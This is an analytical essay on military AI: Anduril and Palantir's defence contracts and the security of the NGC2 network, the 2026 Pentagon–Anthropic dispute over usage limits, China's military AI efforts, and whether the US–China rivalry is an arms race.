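Anduril had sales of about $2bn in 2025, made a loss, and was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $60bn, or 30 times its sales. Lockheed Martin's market value of $118bn is less than twice its sales. Anduril's investors are therefore paying for weapons that it has yet to make. It has spent $1bn on a factory in Ohio, but The Economist calls its ability to manufacture on anything like the big defence contractors' scale "untested".

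Palantir can expand more easily because an extra copy of a program costs very little. The software equivalent of LaPlante's questions is whether a program still works and stays secure when the whole army uses it.

### Landing craft and city streets

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, thinks AI will easily recognise targets in a war over Taiwan. He told The Economist in 2024 that the task ahead was to stop a fleet of landing craft in the Taiwan Strait, and that people who imagined a drone picking out one man's face were thinking of the last war. He said a missile launcher's visual, electronic and thermal signature is so distinctive that "you just can't be wrong". He also expected the armed forces to have simulated 99% of a war with China many times before it began.

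Joshi accepts much of this for open water. He told Schneider that software looking for ships during an invasion would not hit something else by accident, and Horowitz added that fishing boats would have left the strait by then. But Joshi said that urban warfare "is not going away", and he worries much more about how long autonomy will take to cope with cluttered places with several levels, some underground, such as Taipei, Gaza or Beirut. Luckey concedes that AI will be least relevant in "dirty, messy, awful" city fighting.

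So the three men largely agree about cities, but the claim that the software can't be wrong at sea is doubtful. Joshi argues that it would be unlikely to hit civilians there. It could still waste missiles on the wrong objects, because an enemy will try to fool it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told The Economist that someone could print patterns on a lamppost that would make a weapon identify it as a tank. Software that also checks heat and radio signals is harder to fool, but a simulation only prepares it for tricks that the designers thought of.

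The argument also assumes an invasion. In a blockade of Taiwan, which The Economist's leader names as another danger, merchant ships might still be at sea, and telling them apart from military targets would be much harder. Even in an invasion, if some landing craft got through, the fighting would move towards the cities, where Luckey expects the technology to help least.

### Fast prototypes and slow approval

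The British experiment StormCloud is good evidence that technology firms can build quickly. In late 2021 the Royal Navy asked Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for a better way to coordinate commandos with a frigate's missiles. They worked with firms including Anduril and BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, and had a system to demonstrate within 12 weeks.

According to The Economist, the experiment used a network of radios to let marines, drones and other sensors share what they detected. Small computers strapped to commando vehicles with bungee cables processed some of the data on the spot, and satellites carried the rest to distant servers. The software then chose where to send drones, identified objects and suggested which weapon should hit which target. An officer involved in the experiment, and so not a neutral judge, said the system was "miles ahead" of human officers in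 a conventional headquarters for speed and reliability.

StormCloud then slowed. An officer blamed internal politics and red tape over accreditation, the process of certifying that new technology is safe to connect to military networks. The second phase received only £10m. The officer said that if Britain had seriously expected a war soon, it would have spent more than £100m and put the system into service within weeks or months. This fits Joshi's diagnosis, because the companies had done their part in 12 weeks but could do little about the ministry's budget or approvals.

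An American case shows why accreditation exists. In 2025 the US Army gave Anduril a $100m contract for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said that eight weeks later it had a working prototype in a field test. On 5 September an internal army memo said that the system should be treated as "very high risk".

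BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open all the data and applications, regardless of security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the army had not checked. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. An enemy who got in might have stayed undetected.

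Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The army's chief information officer described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing flaws. This is partly fair, because prototypes should have faults, and Joshi wants armies to tolerate failure in small projects. But a command network connects everything else, so an intruder could do far more harm through it than through one faulty drone. Early prototypes of the network need not be in Radakin's "fail-safe" group, but the network should be there before units depend on it in war.

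The army evidently remained confident. After months of parallel trials with a Lockheed Martin team, it chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the common data layer, through which all of NGC2's other systems exchange information. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that this work falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20bn. The award is a strong endorsement of the product, but it does not show that the product has passed a security test.

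### Who controls the software?

Lockheed Martin will now help to install Anduril's data layer, with Lattice as the backbone of the whole network. This may be efficient, but it would make Anduril hard to replace.

Joshi's account of Helsing shows why a defence firm might want to build both hardware and software. He compared Helsing to Tesla when it builds its own drones instead of fitting its software to other makers' airframes. Tesla first put its technology into another company's cars, then built its own because it was easier to design the car and the code together.

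Horowitz calls the vehicle a "truck" and its software the "brain". He warns that if a truck accepts only its maker's brain, the buyer is stuck with that company and will probably pay more over time. He wants governments to insist on open designs and own more of the intellectual property. The army's arrangement with Anduril will be much safer if the army can replace Lattice without rebuilding everything connected to it.

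A dispute in 2026 showed that a supplier can also limit what its customer does. In January the Pentagon began requiring every AI model it contracted for to be available for "all lawful purposes". Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, was then the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, according to *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi, 2026). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

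In March, a federal judge temporarily halted the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a risk, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). That was harder than it sounds, as the armed forces reportedly used Claude in their strikes on Iran one day after the designation (WBUR, 2026).

Courts have since disagreed with each other. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic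 has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so.

Whatever the courts decide, both sides have learned that they are vulnerable. The Pentagon had come to rely on a product whose maker could set conditions on its use, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other commercial firms may now hesitate to sell to the Pentagon, which would leave it with fewer competing suppliers. A company like Anduril, which earns nearly all its revenue from defence, is less likely to turn down Pentagon work, but it also has much more reason to lobby for more of it.

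Allies have even less control. The University of Oxford (2026) points out that Anthropic's models reach Britain's defence ministry mainly through Palantir, so a dispute between the American government and Anthropic could force Britain to replace software it bought from Palantir.

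## How strong is China's military AI, and is there an arms race?

In the same June 2024 briefing that described StormCloud, The Economist judged that China was pursuing many of the same military AI technologies as America but seemed slow to put them to use. It also judged that America had pulled ahead in the most advanced models.

The verdict on China is The Economist's, since the article has no byline. Two American think-tanks whose analysts it quotes, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security, publicised it without naming a writer, the second as The Economist's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024). Joshi may well have written it. He was defence editor at the time, and a University of Oxford biography lists modern warfare and defence technology among the subjects of his briefings. The article also puts decision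 support ahead of killer robots, as he did to Schneider eight months later.

### What the PLA wants from AI

American officials once feared that China's lax privacy rules and its control over private companies would give the PLA more data, and so better algorithms and weapons. By 2024 they worried less. The briefing cited a CSET study of procurement records, which found the two countries "devoting comparable levels of attention to a similar suite of AI applications". Such records show what an army wants to buy but are little evidence of whether the products work.

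The PLA's own publications give a similar picture. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals for their RAND Corporation study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that the PLA's interests do not differ markedly from those of other armed forces.

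The PLA calls its military AI programme "intelligentization", the last of three stages in President Xi Jinping's plan. The PLA first acquires modern weapons in large numbers, then digitises and connects them, and finally uses AI to manage the data they produce and speed up decisions. The aim is to match or surpass the American armed forces by mid-century.

Much of the research concerns the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers have worked on software that spots radar jamming, recognises types of aircraft, tracks ships and guides missiles. Some have tried to predict intent, for example whether an approaching drone is there to attack, watch or act as a decoy. Two authors from an air-defence brigade describe how the steps might fit together. Software would publish a live list of targets, estimate what each available weapon could do to them and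 assign the tasks, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers. Commanders would no longer decide in advance which weapon attacks which target.

This is decision support in Joshi's sense, and on the public evidence America is well ahead in using it. American forces used Maven against Iran in 2026, whereas Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of AI speeding up PLA targeting. They found much more about AI in warehouses, including statements from units of the Chinese army, navy and air force that they use it to manage stock. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, since reports about warehouses reveal little that is sensitive. Still, the CSET finding has held up only as a comparison of what the two armed forces want.

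### The lead in models

The briefing cited figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, showing that America produced 61 notable machine-learning models in 2023, Europe 25 and China 15. The Economist attributed America's lead partly to its restrictions on chip exports.

Counting models is a poor way to measure how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed this in early 2025 when it released a model close to the American leaders. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* took the release as a sign that China was closer to parity than people had thought. It also reported that, according to Chinese military analysts, DeepSeek's models could already perform many military functions. In late 2026 the strongest public models are still American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download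 and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months.

So the judgement that America leads has held, but the lead is much smaller than 61 to 15 suggests. A lead of a few months also matters little to an armed force that takes two years to get a new programme into its budget. Open-weight models have another advantage for the PLA: it can run them on its own secure networks, where their makers have little power to restrict how it uses them. The Pentagon did not have that freedom in its dispute with Anthropic.

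However, the briefing noted that the models Epoch counted were not the ones used in military systems. That is no longer true in America, where the armed forces reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran. America's lead has shrunk, but its armed forces now benefit from it sooner.

### Officers, data and autonomy

Sam Bresnick of CSET told The Economist that the PLA might lack the technical talent to build world-class systems, and that its centralised decision-making might hinder AI decision support. The newspaper added that many Chinese experts worried about "untrustworthy" AI.

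PLA authors have since made much the same complaints. They say they lack real-world data, particularly for complex air combat and underwater operations, and propose filling the gap with simulated data. The shortage is a serious handicap for a force that has not fought a major war in decades, while Russia and Ukraine collect combat footage every day. PLA authors also worry about hidden back doors, AI models that make things up, and "information cocoons", in which an officer stops looking beyond what the software shows.

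The PLA's talent problem extends to its commanders. It has long criticised officers for "five incapables": they struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make a decision, deploy forces and handle surprises. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may try to use advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. That could work for routine tasks. But an officer who cannot judge a situation is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong about it, so Bresnick's doubt still seems reasonable. The evidence is lopsided, though, because the PLA discusses its faults in print, and armies that don't are not necessarily better.

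Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The Economist that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". This judgement has dated more than the others. In September 2025 China paraded what it called unmanned intelligent forces through Beijing. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarms in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. The drones flew in formation and divided up tasks such as reconnaissance of several targets. China has also released footage of a GJ-11 drone working alongside a piloted J-20 fighter.

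These are real advances on 2024, but parades and televised tests are weak evidence of what a weapon can do in war. A swarm that divides up its work on a test range may fail when an enemy jams the links between its drones. The *People's Daily* gave three examples of the parade's intelligentization beforehand, but two were only simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for registering and monitoring the equipment. Wang and colleagues regard swarms as an area of active development rather than a mature capability. Stokes's remark is now too strong as a description of what China has tested, but there is still little public evidence against it as a description of what ordinary PLA units have in service.

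### Who can make the drones?

China's clearest advantage is manufacturing. Chinese firms made the vast majority of drones sold in America in 2024, according to the briefing, and even Ukraine's drones depend on Chinese parts. Wang and colleagues call China a global leader in cheap drones and cite earlier RAND work suggesting that AI may favour quantity over quality. If so, China could gain more from decent guidance software than a country with better software but fewer drones.

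The PLA is also well placed to draw on civilian industry. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes how the PLA operates under "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between commercial and military users. For instance, software for driverless delivery vehicles could be used in army supply trucks.

Joshi told Schneider on ChinaTalk that an army may have remarkable AI for finding targets, but "you don't have deterrence" if it lacks the firepower to keep hitting them week after week. He was thinking of Western armies, and quoted a warning in the British Army Review that an enemy might field more units than Britain had sensors or long-range weapons to deal with. America has the same problem with China, and has already run short of parts for its small drones.

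But the advantage is greatest in small, short-range drones, and the Taiwan Strait is more than 100 kilometres wide, so China's drone factories would help an invading army more after it landed than during the crossing. They would also help it replace its losses in a long war, which may matter more.

### Is each side arming because of the other?

In an arms race, each side builds up its military because it fears the other. Two countries that buy similar weapons are not necessarily in an arms race, since both might be responding to the same new technology or to different enemies.

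The 2024 briefing explains how AI could produce such a race. If one army uses AI to find and hit targets more quickly, its opponent may have to do the same to keep up. For example, a missile launcher that needs ten minutes to fire and drive away is fairly safe from an enemy who takes 20 minutes to find and strike it. If AI cuts the enemy's time to five minutes, the launcher's crew and the commanders who give it targets must act faster. Air defence has worked this way for decades, because incoming missiles leave people too little time to respond.

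This pressure is real, but besides using AI, the launcher's owner could buy decoys, jam the enemy's sensors or hide the launcher better, as Iran did with much of its arsenal in 2026. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that China's rivals could respond to faster PLA targeting with interference and deception.

What the two sides say about each other is better evidence of fear. Hicks meant Replicator to deter the PLA, and Horowitz told Schneider that the scale of the Chinese challenge was unlike anything he had seen in his lifetime. In China, Fu Wanjuan of the defence-technology university writes of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Other researchers there warn that a "hegemonic country", which in context means America, will intervene abroad more readily if it deploys autonomous weapons widely. Their article also warns of an arms race. Each side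 is therefore planning against the other's AI, which is a large part of what defines an arms race.

In 2026 the New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* reported that China, America, Russia and others had stepped up their competition in AI-backed weapons, and that some had compared the build-up to the dawn of the nuclear age. A Wall Street Journal article from June, reposted as *AI in warfare* (2026), described America as "stumbling into an AI arms race".

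These reports are good evidence that the build-up is widening, but weaker evidence that America and China are driving it. The Journal's article opens with Oleksiy Babenko, a Ukrainian who makes drones to fight Russia's invasion. He thinks killer robots might be a danger in 50 years, but expects the Russians to kill him within a year if he does not build them. The counter-drone systems that the Pentagon sent to the Middle East in 2026 also had little to do with China.

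### A competition to adopt

Paul Scharre rejects the term "arms race", at least for spending. He is a former army ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security. According to the summary of his October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and called the rivalry an "adoption competition" over which military culture can make good use of the technology.

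On a budget of about $850bn, 1% is $8.5bn, so the United States is plainly not putting everything it has into military AI. But an arms race depends on how spending changes in response to a rival, and one country's share in a single year cannot show that. It is also hard to know what to count. The Economist's briefing said the Pentagon spent less than 1% of its budget on all software, which ought to include most AI. And American companies pay for the most advanced models themselves, so much of the money behind the Pentagon's AI never appears in its budget.

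Scharre's argument about adoption is stronger. He told Rodriguez that in most military revolutions, working out how best to use a new weapon mattered more than getting it first or even having the best version. Horowitz makes a similar distinction between inventing AI and adopting it. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and budget rules hold the government back. "Maybe the PRC will get there later, but adopt the upside faster," he said.

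In targeting, the public evidence so far goes against Horowitz's worry. America has used AI at scale in a war, while the PLA has published articles about doing so but is not known to have done it. His worry is better founded for cheap drones, where China has the factories and the Pentagon has been trying for three years to get orders filled.

The distinction changes what a government should do. If America is losing an arms race, the obvious response is to buy more weapons, which gives China a reason to buy more too. If it is losing a competition to adopt AI, it should fix its budget process and train its officers, which Beijing would probably find less threatening. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that the arms-race metaphor is harmful for other countries, because it makes their interest in having their own AI look like choosing a side.

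Yet Scharre himself fears an "arms race in speed". He compares it to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms react within milliseconds and have caused sudden market crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can pause a war that way. He also points out that a government can count its rival's ships and aircraft but cannot easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better. It may then build more in case its rival is ahead, or start a war because it assumes its own software is better and expects to win.

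The term "arms race" therefore fits some parts of the rivalry better than others. It fairly accurately describes the pressure for faster targeting and programmes like Replicator that one side designed with the other in mind. On the available figures, it describes military AI spending as a whole poorly. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to losing control of AI. If PLA planners also neglect these risks, that is a bad sign for the parts of the rivalry that most resemble an arms race.

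### Would either side attack to stop the other getting there first?

Schneider asked Horowitz whether a country might attack to stop a rival that was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Horowitz answered, and Joshi took no part in the exchange.

Horowitz said that a Chinese attack of this kind would depend on three assumptions:

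- AGI is a finish line, and whoever crosses it gains a sudden jump in capability.
- Second place is worth nothing, because the winner immediately cancels out everything its rivals have.
- Progress is visible, so the attacker knows what to hit and when.

He doubts all three. AI may keep improving without a single moment when it becomes "general", and people tend to raise the standard once a machine meets it. A country that comes second may be able to catch up. Schneider cited DeepSeek as evidence that a follower could now be three months behind, compared with three years for the hydrogen bomb. Governments also may not learn promptly what a rival's laboratory has achieved.

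The attacker would have to be nearly certain, because it would be starting a war with a nuclear power. Horowitz argued that a leader with even a little doubt would rather wait and try to catch up. He added that a surprise attack in peacetime, with no crisis under way, would be almost unprecedented.

This is a convincing case against an attack under conditions like today's, though its second step could weaken. If AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, a three-month lead might grow instead of shrinking, and coming second would look much worse. Horowitz said his views could change. Leaders might also wrongly believe the race has a finish line and act on that belief.

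Schneider suggested that sabotage was more likely than open war, citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Horowitz agreed that China could become "a lot more unpleasant" but doubted that sabotage would be decisive, because Stuxnet was very hard to carry out and destroying one of many data centres would not stop AI development. If China harmed American researchers and America found out, China would risk the war it was trying to avoid.

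### What Joshi's remarks imply

Joshi does not seem to have called the rivalry an arms race in public. He did not use the phrase in his farewell essay in The Economist or when he discussed China with Horowitz and Schneider.

Joshi's remarks about production and adoption put him closer to Scharre and Horowitz than to people who expect the first country to reach AGI to win. A better model does little for an army that cannot buy it, train with it and supply enough weapons to act on its output. This view is consistent with there being an arms race, since countries in arms races have traditionally tried to produce more weapons than their rivals. If America and China both spent more on the new ways of war, as his essay implies they should, each would have more to fear from the other.

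Joshi's discussion of China is more about war than about AI. He thinks that after watching the war in Ukraine, the PLA "can hardly be relishing the thought" of occupying a place as technologically adept as Taiwan. Submarines, which modern sensors have exposed less than any other military platform, could attack the PLA's supply lines. He takes only limited comfort from this, because political leaders seem to be "perennial optimists" about what war can achieve.

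He also worries about how America expects to fight. It plans to paralyse China's decision-making by attacking the systems that connect its forces, while leaving many individual ships and aircraft alone. Franz-Stefan Gady, an Austrian military analyst, warns in the essay that this would mean very fast attacks on systems that China also uses to control its nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then have to decide within minutes whether America was trying to disarm them.
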